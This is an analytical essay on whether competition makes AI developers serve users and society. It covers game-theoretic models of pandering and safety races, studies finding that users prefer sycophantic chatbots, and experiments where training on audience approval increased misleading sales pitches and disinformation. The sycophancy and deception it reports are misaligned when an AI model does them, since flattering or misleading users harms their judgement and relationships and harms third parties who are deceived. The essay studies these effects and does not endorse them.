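The doctor can reward honesty only if she knows that the honest model is worth 0.6 to her and the biased one 0.5. If the biased model seemed worth 0.65 during her trial, company B's honest offer would fail. Collina and colleagues assume that users know how each model behaves and can work out its average value to them. That is a strong assumption for credence qualities such as the soundness of medical advice.

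The providers also have to commit to fixed behaviour. This is reasonable for a model that stays the same after release, but developers can update their products at any time. Suppose company B wins the doctor with an honest model and then adjusts it to favour its own drug. She is protected only if she notices and can credibly threaten to leave, so the discipline condition applies again. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may fit less well as AI systems become more changeable.

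They also assume that providers reach an equilibrium, although finding one may be extremely hard. Yachbes and Tardos cite earlier work showing that in a related game with several senders, even calculating one sender's best response is intractable in general.

For safety, the most important limit is that the guarantee covers only the user's own utility. If the user is a swindler, a perfectly aligned model helps with the swindle. Suppose some providers lose 0.3 whenever their model assists a fraud. This reluctance counts as one more bias in the theorem, and the condition is met if even one provider wants what its customers want, however scrupulous the others are. The swindler then gets full help. Catastrophic risks raise the same problem even with honest users, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

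If every provider loses 0.3 from helping with fraud, their reluctance to help can survive competition for the same reason that the long sessions did. A law that fined all developers for assisting fraud could create this kind of shared bias.

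## The case that markets reward telling users what they want to hear

The doctor in Collina and colleagues' model can reward honest advice because she knows how well each AI serves her. Real users may not know, because they can enjoy *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good, without noticing that the advice has got worse. If they come back for more, competition gives every developer a reason to make its AI sycophantic. The harm then falls mainly on the developer's own customers, whom the market ought to protect best.

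### Why politicians pander

Snyder (2011) tells how Earl Warren, then governor of California, denounced a plan to make the University of California's faculty sign loyalty oaths. Seven months later, facing a difficult reelection in 1950, he proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they were not Communists. Polls showed that frightened voters wanted the law, but Kenneth Shotts, a political economist at Stanford, argues from Warren's later writings that Warren knew it violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably achieve little.

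In 2001, Shotts, Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Herron used the case as an example of pandering. Shotts and Scott Ashworth later attributed the temptation to pander to how voters judge decisions: they reelect a politician who did the popular thing unless it proves wrong, but reelect one who did the unpopular thing only if it proves right.

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, worked out when officials have reason to pander. In their model, an official chooses between two actions and then faces an election. Voters believe that one action is more likely to be right, but only the official knows which one is. Voters don't know in advance whether she shares their interests. If they learn nothing about the results before they vote, an official who values another term more than making the choice she prefers always takes the popular action, even if she shares the voters'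 interests and knows they are mistaken. Her expertise is wasted, because voters could have made the same decision without her.

This changes if voters sometimes learn the truth in time. Let q be the chance that they do. The official values making the choice she prefers at 1 and another term at δ. Suppose she shares the voters' interests and knows that the unpopular action is right.

1. If she takes the unpopular action, she gets 1 now and keeps her job only if voters find out that she was right. That is worth 1 + qδ in total.
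2. If she takes the popular action, she gets nothing now but keeps her job unless voters find out that she was wrong. That is worth (1 − q)δ.
3. Pandering pays if (1 − q)δ ≥ 1 + qδ, which simplifies to δ(1 − 2q) ≥ 1.

If another term is worth twice as much to her as making the right choice, she panders only when q is at most 0.25. If it is worth ten times as much, she panders when q is at most 0.45. Once q reaches 0.5, she has no reason to pander, however much she values another term, because the right choice is at least as likely as the popular one to keep her in office.

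With enough feedback, the threat of losing office can make even an official who doesn't share the voters' interests do what is best for them. A low chance of detection only weakens the market's threat in the discipline condition, but here it makes the threat push the official toward the wrong choices, so she would serve voters better if she had no election to win.

Maskin and Tirole also found that elected officials have less reason than unaccountable ones to pay to find out which action is right, and more reason to pay for opinion polls. An AI developer in the same position would spend money measuring what users like instead of checking whether the answers are true. The theory is about governments, but Maskin and Tirole suggested it might extend to newspapers and television networks, which pander by confirming their audiences' prejudices.

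### How approval turns into flattery

An invented example shows how a chatbot could get more approval by always agreeing with users than by being honest. Suppose users state an opinion in each of 100 conversations and are right in 70 of them. They approve of 90 percent of the answers that agree with them and 60 percent of the answers that correct them. An honest model agrees 70 times and corrects users 30 times, so it gets 70 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.6 = 81 approvals. A model that always agrees gets 100 × 0.9 = 90, even though it misleads users 30 times.

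Now suppose users discover some of those 30 errors before rating the answers, and don't approve answers they know are wrong. If they discover 10, the agreeable model gets no approvals from those conversations and 90 × 0.9 = 81 from the other 90, the same total as the honest model. Flattery therefore earns fewer approvals than honesty once users discover more than a third of the errors before rating.

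In general, the share that has to come to light is 1 − c/a, where a is the approval rate for agreement and c is the approval rate for correction. This share doesn't depend on how often users are right. If users approved of 80 percent of corrections instead of 60, perhaps because the model corrected them more tactfully, the share would fall from a third to a ninth.

The timing of ratings also matters, because users may rate an answer long before they learn whether it was good. A programmer often finds out within minutes whether code runs, but a man whose chatbot tells him he was right to stop speaking to his sister may not learn otherwise for years. Developers should therefore gain most from flattery where quality is hard to judge even after use (a "credence quality"), as it often is in personal advice.

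User approval affects training as well as sales. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores higher. If people favor answers that agree with a mistaken user over answers that correct the mistake, training would make agreement more common. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, but it becomes pandering if the developer discovers the flattery and keeps it because users like it.

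Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people's recorded preferences can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful, as Naveed and Fain (2026) recount in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. The best-known case of a model flattering its users is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which drew public complaints.

### Whether people prefer the flattering model

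*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took the poster's side or agreed with Reddit. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

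In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9 percent higher in quality and rated their own likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13 percent higher. They also trusted the flattering model more. In the live chats, people who used it rated their own behaviour 25 percent more right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Part of this harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who isn't the developer's customer and may not know a chatbot was involved.

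Participants called the flattering model "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the other model. This is a problem for the argument from reputation, because customers can't punish flattery that they mistake for objectivity.

However, in the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering model with one instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, rather than with an honest one. People may have preferred the flattering model partly because the other kept condemning them. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and people don't always return to a product when they say they will.

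In a fairer comparison, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled models. One affirmed their views, one was neutral and presented several perspectives, and one challenged them. All three had the same instructions on tone. When asked which model they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

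People who chose the sycophantic model tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic model scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and validation, but not measurably higher for practical advice and new perspectives. So at least some users seem to want something other than good advice, and they may be getting it. But 45 percent chose another model, so a less flattering developer could still win a sizeable group of users.

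To test whether users tire of flattery over time, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either talk to one of the three models every other day for three weeks or use no AI. The sycophantic model's users found their conversations more helpful throughout, and increasingly felt that it understood them. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral model's users (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Because the researchers assigned the models, the study can't show how many people would have left, but it suggests that three weeks is too short for most users to connect an effect like this with the chatbot.

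Naveed and Fain's experiments suggest a limit to the benefits of flattery. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with four personas, which were objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic, and the model's default. The objective persona was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, this persona still ended up right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the default and 8.7 percent for the strongly sycophantic persona. Without this pressure, all four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

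Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, each with one persona. On five-point scales, the objective persona scored lower than the default for both satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly better than the default. In these conversations, a developer would have lost approval by making the model more objective, but would not clearly have gained any by making it more flattering.

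The default may already have agreed with users as much as they wanted. It sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80 percent of the time on questions where 50 percent would be neutral. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the objective persona's disagreement or its tone. The distinction matters because a developer could fix an unpleasant tone without giving up accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues' results make tone alone an unlikely explanation, since their three models had the same instructions about tone.

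A second experiment, in which 198 people wrote emails with AI feedback, found no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails. Honest feedback may therefore bring little visible benefit on easy tasks, even to a user who cares only about results.

### Training a model to win an audience

These studies measure what people like, but not what happens to a model trained on their choices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effect of such training on two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages at a time and picked one.

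El and Zou used two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In *text feedback*, they also trained the model to predict what each audience member had thought of the two messages. They then had the trained models compete against the originals on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback.

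| Task and harm | Model | Contests won after training | Harm rate before | Harm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
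| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in five of the six rows, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also became more common in both models.

The abstract's sales and election figures need some care because they combine results from different models or training methods. The 6.3 percent increase in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of pitches. In the election results, the 4.9 percent gain in vote share comes from Llama with text feedback, but the increases in disinformation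 and populism come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures do come from the same model and training method. The 188.6 percent rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts.

The rows also show that changes in success do not always match changes in dishonesty. Llama won more contests on social media while its disinformation fell, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but barely more successful. Even where both rose, deception may explain little of the gain. Llama's rate of misleading sales pitches rose by 0.3 percentage points and its win rate by 5.9, so the additional misleading pitches would account for about a twentieth of the improvement even if each had turned a defeat into a victory. By the same calculation, though, disinformation could account for up to half of Qwen's gain in elections.

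El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants compared sales pitches by the original Llama and by the version trained with text feedback. In 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), they said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy, which is close to the simulated result. But the check covered only sales and measured only appeal, so it doesn't show that real buyers reward false claims.

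The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so they couldn't discover that the watch case wasn't silicone, return it or warn other buyers. In Maskin and Tirole's terms, q was zero, the case where theory predicts the worst behaviour. The victims also differ from those in the studies of personal advice. A shop that uses such a model is the developer's customer and may be happy with the sales. The misled buyers are third parties, and the developer hears from them only if the shop does.

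### Whether users punish flattery that they notice

Cheng and colleagues suggested that flattery might still lose its appeal once people recognise it, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found this reaction in about 1.29 percent of the online discussions it covered, in which users said they found it hard to trust ChatGPT because its praise for everything was uninformative. Other users valued the validation and said it had helped their mental health. These discussions can't show how common either reaction is among all users, because most never post about it.

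In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI, a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

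The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings about agreement lowered trust by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary between people) and stated likelihood of returning by 0.11 to 0.15. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, which asked the same question about returning, flattery raised that likelihood by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, judging by the published margin of error. If the two experiments are comparable, the warnings removed about a third to a half of flattery's commercial advantage.

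The warnings didn't measurably change how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends. They also didn't reduce people's sense that the chatbot understood and cared for them, which was a main reason participants chose the sycophantic model in the three-week study's companion experiment. Users can apparently know that a chatbot flatters and trust it a little less, but still accept its version of events.

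Every participant used a flattering model, so the experiment doesn't show whether warned users would switch to an honest one. A general warning also gives users less information than a specific error does. In the invented example, flattery was no longer an advantage once users saw that particular answers had been wrong, and a warning banner can't identify those answers.

Independent evaluators could supply some of that information. Maskin and Tirole argued that they can raise q, but that an evaluator who also depends on public approval may pander like the official. A website that ranks chatbots by users' votes could have this weakness. Shotts and Ashworth pointed out that even unbiased commentators make mistakes. A politician who fears that they will wrongly condemn an unpopular but correct decision may pander more than he would without them. A developer whose model gives users unwelcome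 but accurate answers would face the same risk from an evaluator that sometimes marks those answers as wrong.

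## The case that competition favours speed over safety

The fourth view of the market is about harm that falls mostly on people other than the user, unlike flattery, which mostly harms users, who can at least stop using the product. A developer that releases a model before its rivals gains customers and data. If the model turns out to be dangerous, strangers or society at large suffer most of the harm. Customers then have little reason to punish haste and some reason to reward it, because it gets them better models sooner.

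*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) quotes the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who warned in 2023 that the world was "witnessing a race to the bottom that must be stopped". It also quotes Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma didn't blame rivals in particular in that passage, and he added that he had seen the same thing in himself and in wider society. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote another model of the race, said in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that "the more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes".

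### Why customers don't punish harm to strangers

Under the discipline condition, a developer can profit from endangering outsiders if its customers stay even after they find out about the danger.

Suppose a developer with 10 million customers rushes out a model that is worth $100 a year more to each of them than a careful rival's. Rushing adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost each of the country's 300 million people $50,000. Each customer's own expected loss from the rush is therefore $50 a year.

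A customer who leaves gives up $100 and cuts the developer's revenue by one ten-millionth, which won't change what the developer does. She has no selfish reason to leave, even if she knows about the risk and dislikes it. Customers would have no selfish reason to leave together either, because as a group they gain $1 billion a year from the faster model and lose $500 million. The whole country loses $15 billion, but about 97 percent of that falls on people who aren't customers.

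Some customers care about strangers, and a bank may care about its reputation. But telling customers more about the risk, which would help with most harm to users, does little to protect others unless customers are willing to pay for other people's safety.

A disaster would usually hurt the developer too. Whether the developer rushes depends on how much of the harm it expects to bear and how much it gains by releasing early.

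### Two firms deciding when to release

Choi and colleagues list several sources of *first-mover advantage*, the benefit of releasing before a rival. Early users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. A lab with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Customers who have built a model into their work find it costly to switch. Frontier models are also becoming more expensive to develop, so a market of a given size can support fewer developers.

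Their model has two firms, each with a new AI product that may or may not be safe. The game lasts two periods:

1. In the first period, each firm either releases its product or holds it back for testing.
2. A release reveals whether the product is safe. An unsafe product causes a disaster, and the firm then withdraws it.
3. A firm that holds back tests in private. The test never condemns a safe product, and it catches an unsafe one with probability β.
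4. In the second period, a firm that held back decides whether to release, knowing its own test result and what happened to its rival.

A safe product earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself. A disaster costs society D, but the firm pays only its liability L, which is at most D. Firms in the market at the same time split the profit or the liability. If one firm has already released a safe product when the other enters, the first firm keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half.

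Suppose there is a 55 percent chance that the products are unsafe, and they are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. Suppose also that testing is perfect, L is 1, k is 0.8, and both periods count equally.

1. If both firms wait, the tests tell them the truth. With probability 0.45 the products are safe and the firms share the second-period profit, so each expects 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225.
2. If both release early, each earns 0.5 in both periods when the products are safe and pays 0.5 when they aren't. Each expects 0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.175.
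3. If only one releases early, it earns 1 and then 0.8 when its product is safe, and pays 1 otherwise. It expects 0.45 × 1.8 − 0.55 = 0.26. The firm that waited expects 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09.

Each firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does. It gets 0.26 rather than 0.225 if the rival waits, and 0.175 rather than 0.09 if the rival also releases early. In what Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom, both firms therefore release early and get 0.175 each, when each would have got 0.225 if both had waited.

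The race harms other people far more than it harms the firms. Suppose a safe product is also worth 1 per period to consumers and a disaster causes society a loss of 10. The total value to society, including the firms, is then −3.7 if both firms release early and 0.9 if they wait. The two firms bear only 0.1 of this 4.6 loss.

In the same example, a firm that waited whatever its rival did would earn 0.09, while its rival would earn 0.26. If profits pay for the next model, the careful firm would gradually fall behind, so competition would favour the careless one.

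Firms have more reason to rush when their products are similar. If one firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the two will probably have to share the market later, which makes a head start more valuable. If the two products' risks in the example were independent, each firm would release early only if it expected the other to.

### Fear of missing out, and the opposite problem

If the early firm keeps 70 percent of the market instead of 80, a firm that releases alone expects 0.215, slightly less than the 0.225 it gets if both wait. But if its rival releases, it expects only 0.135 from waiting, compared with 0.175 from releasing too. So each firm will wait only if it trusts the other to wait.

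Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome here a race driven by the "fear of missing out". A rival's release makes hurrying more attractive because the firms then share any first-period loss, while a firm that stays out loses part of the later market. A believable promise by one firm to wait could be enough to stop this race, but when k was 0.8, neither firm would have had a reason to keep such a promise.

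*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that people react this way. Participants were paired and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. A company with a board and a legal department may not react like a person in an experiment, though its executives might feel the same pressure.

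Competition can also make firms release later than is best for them. Suppose the chance that both products are unsafe is 60 percent, testing catches only three out of four unsafe products, and a firm that releases early keeps just 60 percent of the market. If both firms release early, each expects a payoff of 0.1. If both wait, each expects about 0.07, because a test sometimes misses the danger. If only one releases early, it expects 0.04, while its rival learns from the release whether the product is safe and expects 0.16. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither releases early, even though both would be better off if both did.

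Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but they are judging it by what would be best for the firms. When a disaster would harm society much more than the firms, outsiders benefit from the delay. The result undermines the claim that competition always rewards speed. Competition rewards waiting when a release mostly shows rivals what can go wrong and being first brings little lasting benefit.

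### More firms, more speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how the value of winning an AI race can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe. The developers in their model choose how careful to be only once, so they can't respond to one another during the race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

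If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. A likely reason is that a firm's safety work matters only if that firm wins the race, and its chance of winning falls from a half with two equal firms to a tenth with ten. Each firm also has more rivals that might finish first.

The paper's strangest result is that firms may keep racing even when they expect a net loss from winning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first firm to build AGI gains 100 if all goes well, but every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, whether or not it took part in the race.

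- With few firms and a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, being first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.
- With more firms and a 40 percent risk, being first is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.
- But if the risk is 40 percent and a rival gets there first, a firm expects −0.4 × 200 = −80.

At the higher risk, every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each would still rather build it first than let a rival do so. Quitting would make sense only if it lowered the risk enough, and one firm among many can't lower it much because, as Dziuda explained in the Harris School article, "other firms are racing".

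Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which success stops being worth having the "critical market size". In the example, the market reaches this size when the risk is one in three, though a bigger prize would change the critical size. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they may also make it safer, because each firm has enough to pursue both speed and safety. Above the critical size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Limiting computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few developers. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

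This is almost the opposite of what Collina and colleagues' work on biased providers seems to imply, since more providers generally meant better service for the user in that work. The two results are compatible because an additional rival can make chatbots more honest with their users while increasing the danger to everyone else.

### Whether one firm's caution slows the others

The Harris School article describes a more hopeful result from the same model. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Rivals who expect the firm to speed up again have no reason to slow down. This result gives some theoretical support to Anthropic's "race to the top", although some developers have since weakened commitments of this kind.

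*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. These two figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates for any real lab. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls much less.

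Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't limit speed. In the model, the accord can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but it doesn't slow the race because each lab still gains just as much by speeding up.

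Firms have more ways to hold back if they can watch each other and change speed at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when this risk is low. When it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race, and they can instead settle on "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

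The risk of disaster from racing may have to be alarmingly high before the firms want to pace. Suppose their profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced and by 5 percent if both paced. If the risk from racing is constant, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that the firms do better by pacing together only when that risk exceeds 5 percent a year. At 3 percent, both would rather race, although the public might find that risk intolerable. The firms in the model care only about their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to society.

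Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can develop a model internally for months before its rival notices, it can build a larger lead before the rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about internal models matters. Ordinary customers can't provide that transparency because they see only what a developer releases.

Leaders of AI companies have asked for help to slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. This fits the theory that each company would like a slower race but fears slowing down alone, though it doesn't prove that the companies are public-spirited. As Bueno de Mesquita pointed out, a firm may want rules for everybody because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics of such rules offer another explanation, that regulation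 could protect established firms and their profits.

### How much depends on the prize for being first

All these models assume that getting ahead is valuable, and their conclusions can reverse when it isn't. The table uses the earlier example with a 55 percent chance of unsafe products and perfect testing, and changes only the early firm's market share and the liability. The four middle columns show one firm's expected profit.

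| Early firm's share (k) | Liability (L) | Both release | Both wait | Releases alone | Waits alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.260 | 0.090 | Both release |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.215 | 0.135 | Either both release or both wait |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.180 | Both wait |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.038 | 0.225 | −0.015 | 0.090 | Both wait |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.225 | 0.535 | 0.090 | Both release and prefer it |

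When the early firm's share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the race disappears. It therefore matters how long a lead in AI lasts. Choi and colleagues cite Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that early users' data may help less if rivals can get similar data or if more data soon stops improving the model. Anthropic released its first chatbot after ChatGPT and still built a large business, so a later entrant can still succeed. But a lead could become more valuable if AI increasingly builds its own successors.

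Gan tried to measure how much of the race comes from the prize and how much comes from each lab bearing only part of the danger. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If that risk is 25 percent, the prize accounts for 44 percent. Both figures are averages over the order in which the two forces are removed, because the order changes the result. Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make labs race at the assumed speed, so the calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether real labs face one that strong.

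Sharing discoveries would reduce the reward for being first. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish all their capability findings slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, because nobody can get ahead and each lab's research exposes all of them to its full danger. Real open-source releases, however, are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can use them too. Choi and colleagues also suggest public support for open models, since cheap alternatives reduce the advantage of being first.

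The outcome for the loser also matters. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* points out that a developer may not want to cut corners if it would rather see a rival win safely than risk a disaster. Suppose a careful developer has a 50 percent chance of winning and a disaster risk of 20 percent. Cutting corners raises its chance of winning to 60 percent and the risk to 30 percent. If the developer values its own safe win at 100 and a disaster at zero, it benefits from cutting corners only if it values a rival's safe win at less than about 17. That value could easily be higher if the market has room for several successful developers, or if founders care who survives.

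Raising liability also ends the race in the table. With k at 0.8, both firms release early until L reaches about 1.06, may still do so out of fear up to about 1.31, and wait above that. Choi and colleagues show that a firm's incentives match society's when L = D/(1 + C), where C is the benefit to consumers. With the earlier numbers, that gives 10/2 = 5, well above the liability needed to stop this race. But a company can't pay more than it owns, which limits how far liability can rise for the worst disasters.

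In the last row, the firms bear very little of the harm. If L is below about 0.82, they earn more in total by releasing early than by waiting. A single company that owned both products would also release early, so competition isn't the cause. Much third-party harm, such as fraud, probably fits this case, because a developer can keep selling while other people bear the harm. Competition matters more for catastrophes large enough to ruin the developers themselves, because they would then have a reason to wait if they could trust each other to do so.

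Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm, but nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. If the firms in the first row had to pay for the harm in both periods, each would expect a payoff of −0.1 if both released, so both would wait. If only outsiders bore the continuing harm, the firms would not have this reason to wait.

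## What customers can see before and after they choose

In the discipline condition, q is the chance that customers find out when a developer cuts corners. Nobody has measured q for AI, and a single number would not fit every case, because some kinds of harm are much easier to notice than others.

### What use reveals

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 10,000. A subscriber who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a 10 percent chance of getting such an answer in that time, and may not recognise it. But 10 million such subscribers would together get a million harmful answers a year. Some of them will complain publicly if the fault is obvious, so q can be high for user harm even though each user sees little of it. Almost all of them may miss a subtle fault, such as slightly wrong medical advice.

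A large business can check more systematically. If its customer-service chatbot holds a million conversations a year and staff read a random 1 percent of them, they should find about one of the 100 harmful answers. Businesses have few other ways to check. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes that developers rarely share training code and often sell access through an API, which lets the buyer's software send requests to a model without having a copy of it. Buyers therefore judge mostly by performance and documentation.

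Customers learn almost nothing about third-party harm from using a model, because they don't see what a swindler does with the same model. Ordinary use may also give them no warning of catastrophic harm. Sometimes even the developer doesn't know how its model is used. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Dario Amodei, when asked about Anthropic's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's model.

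A trial also covers only the model the developer was running at the time. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. The Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep to their safety policies, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety checks. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher infers that users had spent that week with an unannounced new model.

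That inference is based on timing and test scores, and customers could not confirm or refute it. An unannounced change makes earlier experience a poor guide and undermines the assumption in Collina and colleagues' model that providers commit to fixed behaviour.

### What developers report about themselves

A *system card*, or model card, is a developer's published report on a new model. It describes what the model can do, which dangers the developer tested for and which safeguards the developer added. It is often the most detailed information a customer can get about the risk of catastrophic harm, but the developer chooses what to test and how to present the results.

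*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that developers tend to evaluate their main models extensively but often explain too little for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test material. A model trained on the test questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

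Even a careful reader can struggle to learn whether a developer kept its own rules. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher points out that OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but admitted on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that its policy was ambiguous and that it had meant some safeguards to apply only to models that can also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure.

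A strict promise can make a developer's assessment of its own models less reliable. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, said its original pledge created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capabilities that would trigger a pause. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result, but customers can't easily check whether it had.

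System cards and published policies still raise q somewhat, because a few people read them closely and tell others. Breaches are easiest to spot when a rule contains a number. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Customers can see the apparent conflict and judge that argument for themselves.

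### What outside tests add

Outsiders can run public benchmarks on a released model to see, for example, whether it refuses dangerous requests. Testing before release requires the developer's permission, and Wan and colleagues found that only some companies grant it. Neither kind of test shows how a company handles models it uses only internally. Rankings based on users' votes measure which answers people like.

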